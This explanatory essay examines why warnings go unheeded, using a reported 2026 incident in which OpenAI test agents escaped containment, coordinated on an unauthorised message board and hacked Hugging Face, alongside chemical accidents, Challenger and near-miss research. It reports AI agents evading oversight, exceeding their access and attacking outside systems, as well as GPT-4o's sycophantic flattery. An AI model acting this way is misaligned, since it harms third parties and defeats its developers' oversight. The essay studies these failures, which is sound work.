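All of this is OpenAI's description of its own conduct. The company asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the models had behaved, but Redwood Research explains that they looked mostly at July 7 to 13, after the three early warnings. The dates in the chronology are probably reliable, because many come from computer logs and several are embarrassing to the company. There is much less information about why people decided as they did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains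 that the report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. This makes it hard to tell whether a decision that turned out badly was careless.

### The employees' emails

On September 29, *The New York Times* reported a warning that does not appear in OpenAI's chronology. Months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carried the story.

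Some parts of this account are better supported than others. Reporters for the *Times* saw messages in which the employees described their concern. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from the two employees, whom the newspaper did not name. The broader claim that the company habitually gave security a low priority comes from employees and independent researchers. Some of those researchers said that they had found flaws exposing staff messages and users' chat logs, and that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports.

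The headline's word "ignored" is slightly misleading, because by this account the executives read the warning, replied to it and gave the schedule as their reason. They decided to accept a risk, whether or not they thought of it that way. The message board was a different case, because the responsible leaders apparently did not know about it.

In the emails, the employees raised a concern about a missing control, but they could not have known which agents would escape or where they would go. Their criticism matches a gap that OpenAI later described. The company has automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had historically focused them on staff use of coding agents and less on research work such as these tests. In its technical report, OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents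 breached Hugging Face.

A day would have been enough if the team had responded as it did on July 19, when it began stopping the runs within six hours, but would have made no difference if it had responded as the on-call staff did on June 27. Better monitoring would have produced another warning, and someone at OpenAI would still have had to act on it. The estimate also comes from a company that already knew what to look for.

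OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has a dedicated channel for raising concerns, and acknowledged that it needs to improve faster. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the *Times* story, includes his reply. The two employees' account is consistent with OpenAI having such a channel, since their message reached the top of the company.

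Some other staff had raised security concerns internally even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to five unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The article appeared after OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room, which is a very different problem from agents escaping a test. Complaints this general add little to the case that anyone foresaw the breach, because most large companies probably employ people who think security is too lax, and reporters seek them out after something goes wrong. The two emails deserve more weight because they were about monitoring models under test, which is where the failure occurred.

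### Whether the attack was foreseeable

Agents can break out of a test and attack another company only if they have the skill, a tendency to try, and a way out. By early July there was evidence of all three, some of it public and some known only inside OpenAI.

Evidence of the models' hacking skill was already public. On May 11, about two weeks before the first sighting, academic researchers had published ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks based on real security flaws. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 and the earlier GPT-5.4 solved 54, according to results quoted in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI had given the researchers feedback and helped run the test, so it was well placed to know the results.

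A score of 120 out of 898, or about 13%, is little reassurance because many agents were trying to escape and only one had to succeed. METR (2026) and Redwood Research counted roughly 1,200 agents that communicated through the message board. If each had only a 1% chance of finding a way out, 12 would succeed on average, and any of them could tell the rest.

Later models did better. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company's network, which it estimated would take human experts several working days. Another testing organisation, Irregular, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) collects these results and argues that experts should have expected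 models with their safeguards disabled to be capable of an attack like the Hugging Face breach, although the exact details would have been hard to predict.

Epoch AI published its argument the day after OpenAI's disclosure, when the answer was already known, but it relies on older results, so much of the usual objection about hindsight doesn't apply. OpenAI has a partial excuse, because GPT-5.6 Sol and the Mythos model both scored far above the previous trend on Epoch's index of hacking ability. A forecaster extending that trend would have expected weaker models. But OpenAI didn't need to forecast, because it could test the models it had.

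The research model is a harder case, because no one outside OpenAI had published results for it and OpenAI was running the evaluation to find out what it could do. Epoch AI's *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* says the hack did not require a jump beyond the abilities already known from Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If so, OpenAI already knew enough about its existing model to justify stronger isolation for a new one that might be more capable.

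A model may do well on a simulated network and still fail against a live one. OpenAI seems to have shared this doubt, since it wrote in its July 21 statement that the incident implied that "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings." But a company that is unsure whether simulated results will carry over should contain its tests more securely. Strong isolation would have taken some extra time and money even if the simulation overstated the model's ability, but weak isolation would put other companies at risk if it didn't.

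The agents' ability alone would not have shown that they would attack anyone, but Epoch AI cites one published case that came close to showing this. The AI Security Institute accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking task, and the model tried to get into the systems running the test, which set off a security alert. OpenAI later identified impossible tasks as one of the conditions behind its own incident. A single case is weak evidence of how often models behave this way, but it showed that it was possible.

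OpenAI had the strongest evidence of what its agents tended to do and how they could reach outside systems. From late May, one of its teams knew that agents were communicating without permission and getting onto the internet. Together with the published scores, this was enough to predict that agents might attack an outside system, even if nobody could have predicted that the target would be Hugging Face. An outside expert who had studied all the public results would not have known about this behavior, which made the danger immediate.

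### Incidents at Anthropic and Meta

Other AI companies also had weak containment. Sabin reports that in the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real-world systems during testing before release. In a summary, 杨 adds Google and reports that the companies were unaware of the attacks as they happened.

A company that discovers an escape only by searching old logs has a detection problem, which better monitoring might solve. OpenAI had that problem in early May, when agents were leaving messages that apparently no one noticed. By June 27, its staff had the alert and the correct source, but the evaluation continued.

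## How warnings fail to reach decision-makers

OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the June 27 alert when they let the evaluation continue. Many warnings fail earlier, because the person who can stop the work never learns of them or gets them in a form that hides their meaning. This can happen between a company's researchers and its plant, as when the team that studied Morton's dye process in 1995 did not know about the company's own laboratory work. It can also happen between two companies that share a job or between sites of the same company.

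### The explosion at Optima Belle

Optima Belle, in Belle, West Virginia, was a toll manufacturer, meaning it processed other companies' chemicals under contract. In December 2020 it was drying a chlorine bleach compound for Clearon Corporation, which had hired it through a broker, Richman Chemical. The job was to remove the water in the compound's crystals by heating more than 8,000 pounds of the compound in a closed rotating dryer. The compound decomposed and the dryer exploded, killing one worker.

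Clearon's documents listed the compound's decomposition temperature as 240 to 250 °C, and its instructions were to heat the dryer to between 100 and 130 °C. Optima Belle's steam could not heat the dryer much above 130 °C, so the company believed it had a margin of at least 100 °C. According to the CSB's *Fatal Chemical Decomposition Reaction and Explosion at Optima Belle LLC* (2023), tests after the accident showed that a runaway reaction begins at about 81 °C when the compound is in a closed container, which is about 19 °C below the lowest temperature in Clearon's instructions.

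Clearon had in its files a 1989 paper by the chemical company Olin that compiled tests of the compound from the previous decade or so and explained why Clearon told customers never to store the material above 60 °C. Clearon gave Optima Belle the limit without the explanation. It also sent a 1968 paper with test data, but the data were for the dried product, a different substance from the one that went into the dryer. In tests after the accident, the starting material released more than twice as much energy per gram as the dried product.

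Clearon told investigators that it had left out the 1989 paper because it duplicated other documents. But a single employee had assembled the package, and more than a year after the explosion he said he was not aware of any such tests on the compound. The CSB concluded that he had probably never heard of the paper. If so, the warning was lost within Clearon, before the package went to the other company.

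Clearon's experience didn't help either. It had previously dried the compound in a stream of hot air at ordinary pressure, where any gas could escape. It asked for the same type of dryer this time but accepted a closed one, and none of the three companies raised concerns about how the change would affect the process.

Optima Belle could have discovered the danger without Clearon. Its staff searched online databases, and one recalled that there "wasn't much information available." The CSB later found an online estimate that the compound could start heating itself at as low as 45 °C. A competitor of Clearon warned in its safety data sheet that heating above 80 °C could start a self-sustaining decomposition, while Clearon's own sheet included the statement that hazardous reactions "will not occur." Optima Belle could also have commissioned a basic laboratory test, which typically takes a few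 hours.

The CSB recommended that Clearon assign people to compile hazard information, make sure key staff know about past tests and incidents, and set a procedure for passing this knowledge to contractors. It recommended that Optima Belle adopt a written programme for deciding when to run its own tests on a chemical. Both recommendations make sense, because Optima Belle could not have requested a paper it had never heard of, but it could have asked how much heat and gas the compound releases when it decomposes, and refused to start without an answer.

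Vonzella Vincent, who led the investigation, later said that companies remain responsible for safety when they outsource hazardous production, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board reissues call for stronger process safety management standards*. The CSB has since closed one of its recommendations to Clearon as acceptably completed.

### The nitriding plant in Chattanooga

TS USA, in Chattanooga, Tennessee, hardens metal parts by dipping them in baths of molten salt, a process called liquid nitriding. In May 2024 its workers treated five hollow rollers that had small drain holes. Salt solidified at the bottom of one roller and trapped rinse water above it. The workers thought the roller contained only salt, so they put it back in a bath at about 430 °C to melt the salt. The water boiled, the end of the roller blew off, and molten salt erupted over an operator, who died later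 that day.

At least three similar incidents had already occurred at plants belonging to TS USA's French parent company, HEF Groupe, according to the CSB's *Explosion, Molten Salt Eruption, and Fatal Injury at TS USA* (2025).

| Date and place | What happened | What the company wrote down | Who did not hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018, Aguascalientes, Mexico | A capped roller exploded and injured three workers | A 44-page report in Spanish and a five-page version in English | TS USA's plant managers, through any official channel |
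| May 2020, Valentigney, France | A part with a sealed cavity burst; no injuries | A safety alert about protective equipment, with no details of the explosion | TS USA's plant managers |
| September 2023, Chattanooga | Salt erupted while workers treated hollow cylinders; no injuries | Emails asking the customer to add drain holes | HEF Groupe and TS USA's president of operations |

HEF's staff in France had also analysed the danger and identified a risk of explosion if water entered the baths on or inside a part. Their precautions included drying parts first and refusing hollow ones, but the analysis was available only in French. The operating manual that HEF distributed to its plants prohibited parts with closed cavities or blind holes but gave no reason. Neither company could define "hollow" when the CSB asked. The staff in Chattanooga worried about sealed cavities, and they accepted the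 rollers because they were open at both ends.

TS USA also had its own warning when the rollers drained slowly in a trial. On May 15 it asked the customer for larger holes, but it saw this as a question of efficiency and went ahead without an answer. The customer replied about three hours after the explosion.

The CSB concluded that sharing the Mexican findings could have prevented the death. This is plausible, because the Mexican plant had made an illustrated guide showing inspectors how to spot cavities. But the earlier incidents differed from the last one. The part in France contained trapped air, and the cylinders in 2023 had probably trapped salt. A manager who read about all of them would still have had to work out that any cavity could be dangerous, even one with holes.

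Translation alone would not have solved the problem either. TS USA's president of operations believed nobody had been hurt in Mexico, although the Spanish and English reports both listed three injuries. The CSB recommended a safety specialist at each TS USA plant, a company-wide system for sharing hazard analyses and investigations, and regular audits by HEF to check that plants complete corrective actions. It also recommended barriers around the baths, which would protect operators even if the next warning did not reach them.

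### Turner's theory of incubation

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the sociologist Barry Turner used public inquiries into three disasters to explain how organisations overlook danger for years. He developed the theory in his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He argued that people begin with accepted beliefs about what is hazardous and which precautions are enough. During an "incubation period," events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but people miss or misread them. Then an event shows that those beliefs were wrong. The disaster and rescue follow, and people revise their beliefs.

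Turner's theory covers only events that are "not perceived or are misperceived," according to passages quoted in *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work. It does not apply when the only cause is a poor response to a warning that people recognised. The theory therefore covers the agents' message board, whose significance the responsible leaders did not know, but not the OpenAI employees' emails, because the executives who answered them had understood the concern.

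He gave several reasons why people miss such events. One is a decoy, a visible problem that draws attention away from a larger one. Optima Belle's staff concentrated on the real danger of water and contaminants getting into the dryer, and dismissed the danger of overheating. Other reasons include scattered information, out-of-date precautions and a reluctance to fear the worst.

The theory predicts that investigators will find a long build-up of misread events before a disaster, and that the final error will matter relatively little. HEF's record fits, but hindsight makes this a weak test. Turner also made a prediction that people can use before a disaster. As quoted in Management-Issues' *Disaster equals energy plus misinformation*, he expected people working on the same problem to end up with different pieces of information when the problem's goals are vague and hard to measure and no routine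 exists for solving it. Testing a new AI model for dangerous behaviour fits that description better than drying a chemical does.

Critics thought Turner too generous to management. Tombs (1990) reports the objection that Turner noted but did not explore cases in which people wilfully withheld information, and that employers have the power to decide what counts as legitimate knowledge. Turner did acknowledge in his book that powerful groups can specify which hazards they recognise. The remedy depends on whether information is withheld deliberately, because better filing would help an employee who has never heard of a paper but would do little if a manager preferred not to circulate it.

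### Vaughan's structural secrecy

Information can also fail to reach decision-makers when nobody is hiding it. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Diane Vaughan (1998) draws on her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts. She uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure and its relations with its regulators prevent people from knowing and understanding what happens in the workplace. As an organisation grows, its members specialise, work in different places and use technical language that outsiders struggle to follow. Managers then rely on summaries, which leave out some of the information.

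NASA had a system meant to prevent this. Before each launch, engineers distributed their risk assessments, and people from outside their group tried to find flaws in them. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and there was so much paperwork that reviewers had to rely on briefings from the engineers whose work they were checking. They could challenge what they heard but had little chance of spotting an error in the engineers' basic assumptions.

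On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold weather by telephone. Engineers at the company that made the booster rockets advised against launching. Their managers took the company off the line for a private discussion, then came back and recommended launching. People at the other sites did not know the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people elsewhere expected NASA to call off the launch. Vaughan found that nobody had broken NASA's rules.

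Her account predicts that honest organisations will lose warnings while following their own procedures, and will keep losing them after replacing the people involved. It does not explain the explosion at T2 Laboratories, which was so small that its owners saw the early warnings themselves.

Failure is not inevitable in a large organisation either. *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024) compares NASA with US air traffic control, which also works to tight schedules with too little money but has mostly kept flights safe. Controllers have detailed rules for handing over each aircraft when it crosses into a colleague's airspace, so passing on information is part of their ordinary work. At Clearon, it depended on one employee knowing what to look for. The comparison is limited because airliners are standard machines, while the shuttle was experimental and, in that respect, more like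 a new AI model.

Turner and Vaughan would look for different remedies at Optima Belle. If structure was the main problem, sending the 1989 paper would probably have been enough. Yet the staff already had the 60 °C storage limit as a clue but did not ask why it was so far below 240 °C, which suggests their beliefs needed to change too.

### Boundaries inside and between AI developers

A large AI developer typically has researchers who train and test models, security staff who look for intruders, and engineers who keep the systems running. It may also have a team that studies misalignment, meaning model behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. An event can concern all of them, but the first label it gets often determines who hears about it.

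The July outage at OpenAI revealed a real security flaw. Engineers respond to an outage by restoring the service, and security staff respond to a flaw by closing it. Neither job requires anyone to ask why the agents attacked the service or whether their training encouraged them to. A misalignment researcher would ask those questions, and would have had good reason to connect the outage with the message board. TS USA made a comparable mistake when it treated slow drainage as an efficiency problem and wrote only to its customer.

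One inexpensive remedy is to let staff file an incident under several headings, each with its own recipient. For example, staff could mark on a form whether a model did something nobody had instructed it to do, and a "yes" would send a copy to the misalignment team. OpenAI could build such a form into the escalation rules it has promised.

Companies that build products on another developer's model are in a similar position to Optima Belle. Suppose a developer tests a model without internet access and publishes reassuring results, and a customer then connects the model to its own servers. The results may be accurate, but they come from a different setup, much as Clearon's 1968 data came from a different substance. The customer should ask which tools and safeguards were in place during the tests.

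Direct competitors have less reason to talk to each other. Legal liability and trade secrets discourage AI companies from sharing test results, as they do chemical companies. Still, in 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for misaligned behaviour and published the results. But it is unclear from the agreement how much the companies actually exchange, and a planned test of a released model is much less embarrassing to publish than an escape.

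In 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI took four days to connect their investigations, even after Hugging Face had announced the attack. Anthropic and Meta reportedly had not noticed their own models' attacks, so they could not have warned anyone. But if OpenAI had told them in June that its agents were escaping, they would have had a reason to search their logs. Sharing warnings can therefore help even when the other companies have nothing to offer in return.

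### The risk of too many warnings

If staff sent every signal upward, leaders would soon stop reading them. Vaughan's evidence supports this concern, since NASA's reviewers had too much information. The London School of Economics' *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010) also discusses the dangers of reacting to every weak signal.

Suppose a developer's monitors produce 200 alerts a day, or 6,000 a month, and one of those 6,000 is serious. An executive who spent five minutes on each alert would need almost 17 hours a day. If a team instead passes on 60 alerts a month, with a 90% chance of including the serious one, the executive needs about ten minutes a day. The chance that any given alert the executive reads is the serious one rises from 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 67. There is still a 10% chance that the team discards the serious alert, so it has to check samples of what it discards.

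The objection is much weaker in these cases. HEF had three incidents in less than six years, and Clearon needed to send one more paper. At OpenAI, the responders to the July outage needed to know about one message board. Someone had to be responsible for putting this information together, but finding it did not require reading thousands of alerts.

Putting information together does not always require special expertise. After the Challenger disaster, two investigators who were not engineers compared booster damage with temperature across all the launches and found a clear link between damage and cold. The engineers had the same data the night before the launch, but nobody had charted it.

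## Why those who receive a warning carry on

NASA knew about damage to the shuttle's booster seals for more than four years before Challenger broke apart. The managers who could have stopped the flights reviewed the reports and kept launching, and many believed they had dealt with the problem. A manager can also understand a danger well and carry on because stopping would cost the company more than continuing.

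### Normalisation of deviance

Vaughan calls the first process the normalisation of deviance. In her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she describes five steps that NASA and its booster contractor repeated:

1. A signal of danger appears. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded a rubber O-ring, which sealed a joint in one of the boosters. The design allowed for no erosion at all.
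2. Officials formally acknowledge that the risk may have grown.
3. Engineers review the evidence. Their tests indicated that a ring could lose much more rubber than this one had and still seal the joint.
4. Officials formally accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies and returns safely.

At the next review, the engineers compared new damage with damage they had already accepted, so erosion that had surprised everyone in 1981 came to look normal. The damage then got worse. On a flight in April 1985, the first ring in one joint never sealed, and gas eroded the backup ring behind it. NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it before each later flight.

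The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the accident, criticized the reasoning in the third step. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius, and in tests a ring failed only when the cut was three times as deep. NASA called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant the engineers did not understand the joint.

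Vaughan rejected the idea that managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule. If she is right, asking such managers whether they take safety seriously does little good, because they will sincerely say yes. Comparing the latest damage with the original design standard, instead of with the previous flight, would be more useful.

People now apply Vaughan's term "normalisation of deviance" loosely. Literary Hub's account of the idea describes near misses as delaying an inevitable final disaster. The Challenger case doesn't show that disaster is inevitable. Organisations sometimes relax a rule that was too strict and never have an accident, and nobody investigates those decisions.

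### Drift towards the safety boundary

Safety margins can also shrink without anyone reviewing a warning. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explained how in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured the possible ways of doing a job as an area with three boundaries. The organisation runs out of money beyond the first, the staff can't keep up with the work beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third.

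Managers move away from the financial boundary by cutting costs, and staff move away from the workload boundary by finding easier methods. Both tend to bring the work closer to the accident boundary. This can happen without anyone planning it, because people try small variations every day and keep the ones that save money or effort.

People who carry on after a warning see the savings almost at once but may not learn about the lost safety margin for years, especially in a plant with several layers of protection. Suppose a plant has 100 faults a year and four independent checks, each of which catches 90% of faults. One fault in 10,000 gets past all four, so the plant can expect an accident about once a century. If the staff stop doing one check, it can expect one about every ten years. Even then, most managers would see several years of lower costs and no accidents.

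Rasmussen thought safety campaigns help only while the pressure lasts. He preferred to make the boundary visible to the people working near it. At Morton's dye plant, for example, that would have required a temperature chart that didn't stop at 150 °C.

His model is a diagram without units, so a manager can't use it to measure how close the boundary is, and almost any accident looks like drift afterwards. It is more useful as a reason to count things, such as the checks staff have dropped in the past year. It also fits the OpenAI executives' reply to the two worried employees better than Vaughan's theory does, because the executives cited the release schedule and, as far as anyone has reported, did not cite a technical review.

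### Experiments on near misses

Vaughan and Rasmussen both worked backwards from accidents. Experiments can avoid this by giving people identical decisions with different outcomes. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped checks under time pressure. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third it developed a fault but survived by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager whose mission failed.

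In further experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover themselves and chose whether to drive on in weather that might wreck it. Everyone saw the same failure data, but only one group read an extra paragraph about near misses, according to screenshots in Dillon and Tinsley's *Electronic Companion* (2008). That group chose to drive on more often and felt less at risk. Surviving a danger is some evidence that it is smaller than it seemed, so their choice wasn't necessarily an error. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that people were not necessarily lowering their sense of risk by the right amount.

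*The near-miss effect in flood risk estimation* (Bogani, Faccenda and colleagues, 2023) reports a later test by a separate Italian team, using a real near miss. In autumn 2018 a storm caused floods across northern Italy, but the Seveso River, which regularly floods parts of Milan, did not overflow. The team gave 241 people a text about the river's history of flooding, and a randomly chosen group also read that the river had stayed within its banks during the storm. That group rated the risk at 3.92 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.47 for the others. This is a modest difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, and it explained about 3% of the variation in answers. People who lived in flood-prone areas were not significantly more resistant to the effect than others. One storm without a flood was little reason to feel safer, since the river had flooded 104 times in about 40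 years.

The evidence about action is weaker. Bogani and colleagues found no significant direct effect on people's intentions to protect their homes or buy insurance. But they found an indirect link, in which people who saw less risk expected less damage, and those who expected less damage planned fewer precautions. This link is less certain than the result of the randomised comparison because the same questionnaire measured all three.

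Researchers have tested a related habit, judging decisions by how they turn out, much more thoroughly. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered experiment with 692 people that repeated a 1988 study of only 20. Participants rated the decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Those who read that the operation had succeeded rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher, whether the patient or the physician had made it. Even among people who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was 0.64 standard deviations.

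Expertise may not prevent this. In a study summarised by PsyPost, pilots read about other pilots who took off in the same conditions. They judged those who had a close call much like those who had no trouble, and judged those who crashed more harshly.

How a near miss is described also affects how people respond. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw an event as a disaster that did not occur, and that seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect. In *How near misses influence disaster decision-making*, Dillon-Merrill (the Robin Dillon of the earlier studies) calls the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable." An AI developer could truthfully report the same event as "monitoring caught the model" or "the model got past two of three barriers,"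 and the first version would probably make a manager less likely to act.

*Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) also reports ways to weaken the effect. In one of four studies, people prompted to think abstractly judged a manager more harshly after a near miss than people prompted to think about details did. Kirshner attributes this to vivid details distracting people from how often such projects fail.

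Most of these experiments used hypothetical decisions that had no consequences for the participants. NASA's records are closer to real working conditions. Design World reports that on unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010, the agency was better at recognising near misses when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. This is a correlation, so the emphasis may not have caused the improvement. Leaders may have talked more about safety when staff were already paying attention to it.

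### The stopping decision

Even a manager with none of these biases may carry on. Suppose an alarm has a 1% chance of being real. If it is, a $2 million pause would prevent an accident that would cost society $500 million. Carrying on has an expected cost of 1% of $500 million, or $5 million, so pausing is right.

Now suppose the firm would bear only $100 million of the loss, because its insurance, its assets or the law limits what victims can recover. Its own expected loss is then $1 million. The pause costs twice as much, so the firm carries on.

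In general, a pause is worth its cost when

chance that the alarm is real > cost of the pause ÷ cost of the accident

For society the minimum chance is 2 ÷ 500, or 0.4%. For the firm it is 2 ÷ 100, or 2%.

| Chance that the alarm is real | Society's expected loss | Firm's expected loss | Best for society | Best for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $1 million | $0.2 million | Carry on | Carry on |
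| 1% | $5 million | $1 million | Stop | Carry on |
| 1.5% | $7.5 million | $1.5 million | Stop | Carry on |
| 5% | $25 million | $5 million | Stop | Stop |

When the estimate is between 0.4% and 2%, the firm and society want different things, even if they agree about the evidence. Better tests or clearer reports would not resolve the disagreement unless they moved the estimate out of that range. Making the firm liable for the whole loss would resolve it, if the firm could pay.

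The calculation assumes that a pause always prevents the accident. If investigators would find the fault only half the time, the pause saves society an expected $2.5 million and is still worth it. The pause is no longer worth it if they would find the fault less than 40% of the time.

Stopping will also feel like a mistake. A manager who pauses for 100 such alarms spends $200 million and, on average, prevents one accident costing $500 million. The other 99 pauses have no visible benefit. If the manager's superiors judge each decision by its outcome, as people did in the heart-operation experiment, they will see a long series of expensive errors.

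### How much a clean record proves

After several harmless alarms, a manager naturally starts to think the next one is harmless too. How justified this is depends on how rare the danger is.

Suppose a manager considers two theories equally likely, that this type of alarm is always harmless and that each alarm has a 1% chance of being real. The first alarm then has a 0.5% chance of being real. If ten alarms pass without harm, the always-harmless theory becomes slightly more likely, because the chance of this was only 90% under the other theory. But the chance that the next alarm is real falls only to about 0.47%. That is still above society's minimum of 0.4%, so stopping is still right.

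After 41 harmless alarms, the chance that the next one is real drops below 0.4%, and the manager should carry on. A manager who starts with no opinion about the odds would need to see about 750 harmless alarms in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.4% of alarms are real.

If the hazard is growing, even a long record can mislead. Suppose the chance of an accident is 0.1% with a company's first model and doubles with each new one. The first five models have a 97% chance of causing no accident between them. Someone who looked only at that record would conclude that the process worked, but the sixth model has a 3.2% chance of causing an accident, and the eighth 12.8%. Morton's earlier batches were similarly misleading once it moved to larger vessels, because they had been made with more cooling.

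A record is more informative if it includes how close each event came to disaster. Ten alarms with no accidents are reassuring if the first barrier held each time, but if only the last barrier held, they suggest that the other barriers don't work.

### Release dates, rivals and new models

AI developers update their models unusually quickly, which leaves staff little time to gain experience with any one version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, or about one every ten weeks. At one serious alarm a week, staff would see about ten per version, far short of 41. Some experience carries over, because an update keeps much of the earlier model, but nobody knows in advance which behaviour will change.

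A pause becomes more disruptive as the release date approaches. Six months before a launch, a week's delay may have little effect because staff can work on something else. In the final week, it can upset customers and disrupt advertising and other teams' plans. Staff may therefore think a test result justifies a pause in January but find the same result tolerable just before a June launch, although the danger is the same. Evaluations of the finished model tend to come late, when a pause is most disruptive.

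Competition widens the gap between what is best for the firm and what is best for society. Suppose the pause in the earlier example would also let a rival launch first and take $6 million of the firm's profit. Pausing would then cost the firm $8 million instead of $2 million, so it would pause only if the alarm had at least an 8% chance of being real. The minimum chance that justifies a pause for society would hardly change, because customers would still get a product and most of the $6 million would go to another company.

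Developers sometimes argue that pausing would achieve nothing because a less careful rival would go ahead. This argument has some force if the rival's model has the same dangerous ability and the harm would happen either way. It is much weaker when the warning is about the developer's own test environment, because stopping that test removes that danger whatever the rival does.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

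OpenAI has given an unusually detailed account of one decision to carry on despite a warning. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

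Before the release, automated tests of the update's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what they called "vibe checks," and some said that it felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had told them to look for. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release checks did not include a test for it.

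OpenAI says it then had to choose between the favourable metrics and the testers' subjective concerns. It launched the update because users who had tried it responded well, and it later described the decision as "the wrong call."

The metrics were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training signals, and it now thinks they probably made the model more agreeable. Its A/B tests also relied partly on such ratings. A model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on those tests, whether or not its answers were good for people. The testers' unease was vague, but it came from a different kind of check.

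OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days and by Sunday, April 27, had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI could withdraw the model, launching it was less risky than releasing downloadable weights would have been, although withdrawal could not undo the effects of advice that someone had already followed.

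Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. It promised to block launches based on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good." It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users opt in to an early trial and publish known limitations with each update.

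OpenAI's promise to act on qualitative signals is the most important change because it addresses the decision to launch. The new sycophancy tests would catch a repeat of this problem, but not one that nobody has thought to measure. But OpenAI did not say how many testers must object, how strongly, or who would decide. The promise also covered only launches, so it did not settle what on-call staff should do about a test already in progress, which was the question on June 27, 2026.

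### False alarms and the burden of proof

OpenAI's managers have a reasonable defence. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out in its discussion of the episode that models often behave oddly during development and that the cause can be very hard to find. It estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release. If a company ran 100 independent checks and each wrongly flagged 1% of sound models, about 63% of sound models would be flagged at least once, so a company that stopped for every flag would hold back most of them.

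Stopping also has drawbacks that don't appear in the company's accounts. Users wait longer for something useful, and if the update corrects a fault in the old model, they live with that fault in the meantime. People also worry that false alarms will lead staff to ignore real ones, but the evidence is mixed. In 1996 people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the needless evacuation played only a minor role in their decisions about whether to leave, according to research that Dillon-Merrill describes. That research concerns a single false alarm, though, which is very different from an alarm every day.

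All of this is a good argument against stopping for every alarm, but it doesn't settle what to do when nobody can tell whether an alarm is real. That depends on whether people have to prove that it is safe to continue or that it is unsafe. At NASA, contractors normally had to show that the shuttle was ready to fly. Robert Lund, the booster company's head of engineering, told the commission that on the night before Challenger's launch his side felt it had to prove that the shuttle was not ready. His engineers had worrying data about cold weather but could not prove that the seals would fail.

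An engineer facing an alarm with a 1% chance of being right is in the same position. The engineer can't prove that the danger is real, because it probably isn't. If the company requires such proof before pausing, the company will carry on almost every time, including the one time in 100 when the danger is real. Using the earlier figures, that policy costs society an average of $500 million for every 100 alarms, while pausing each time costs $200 million.

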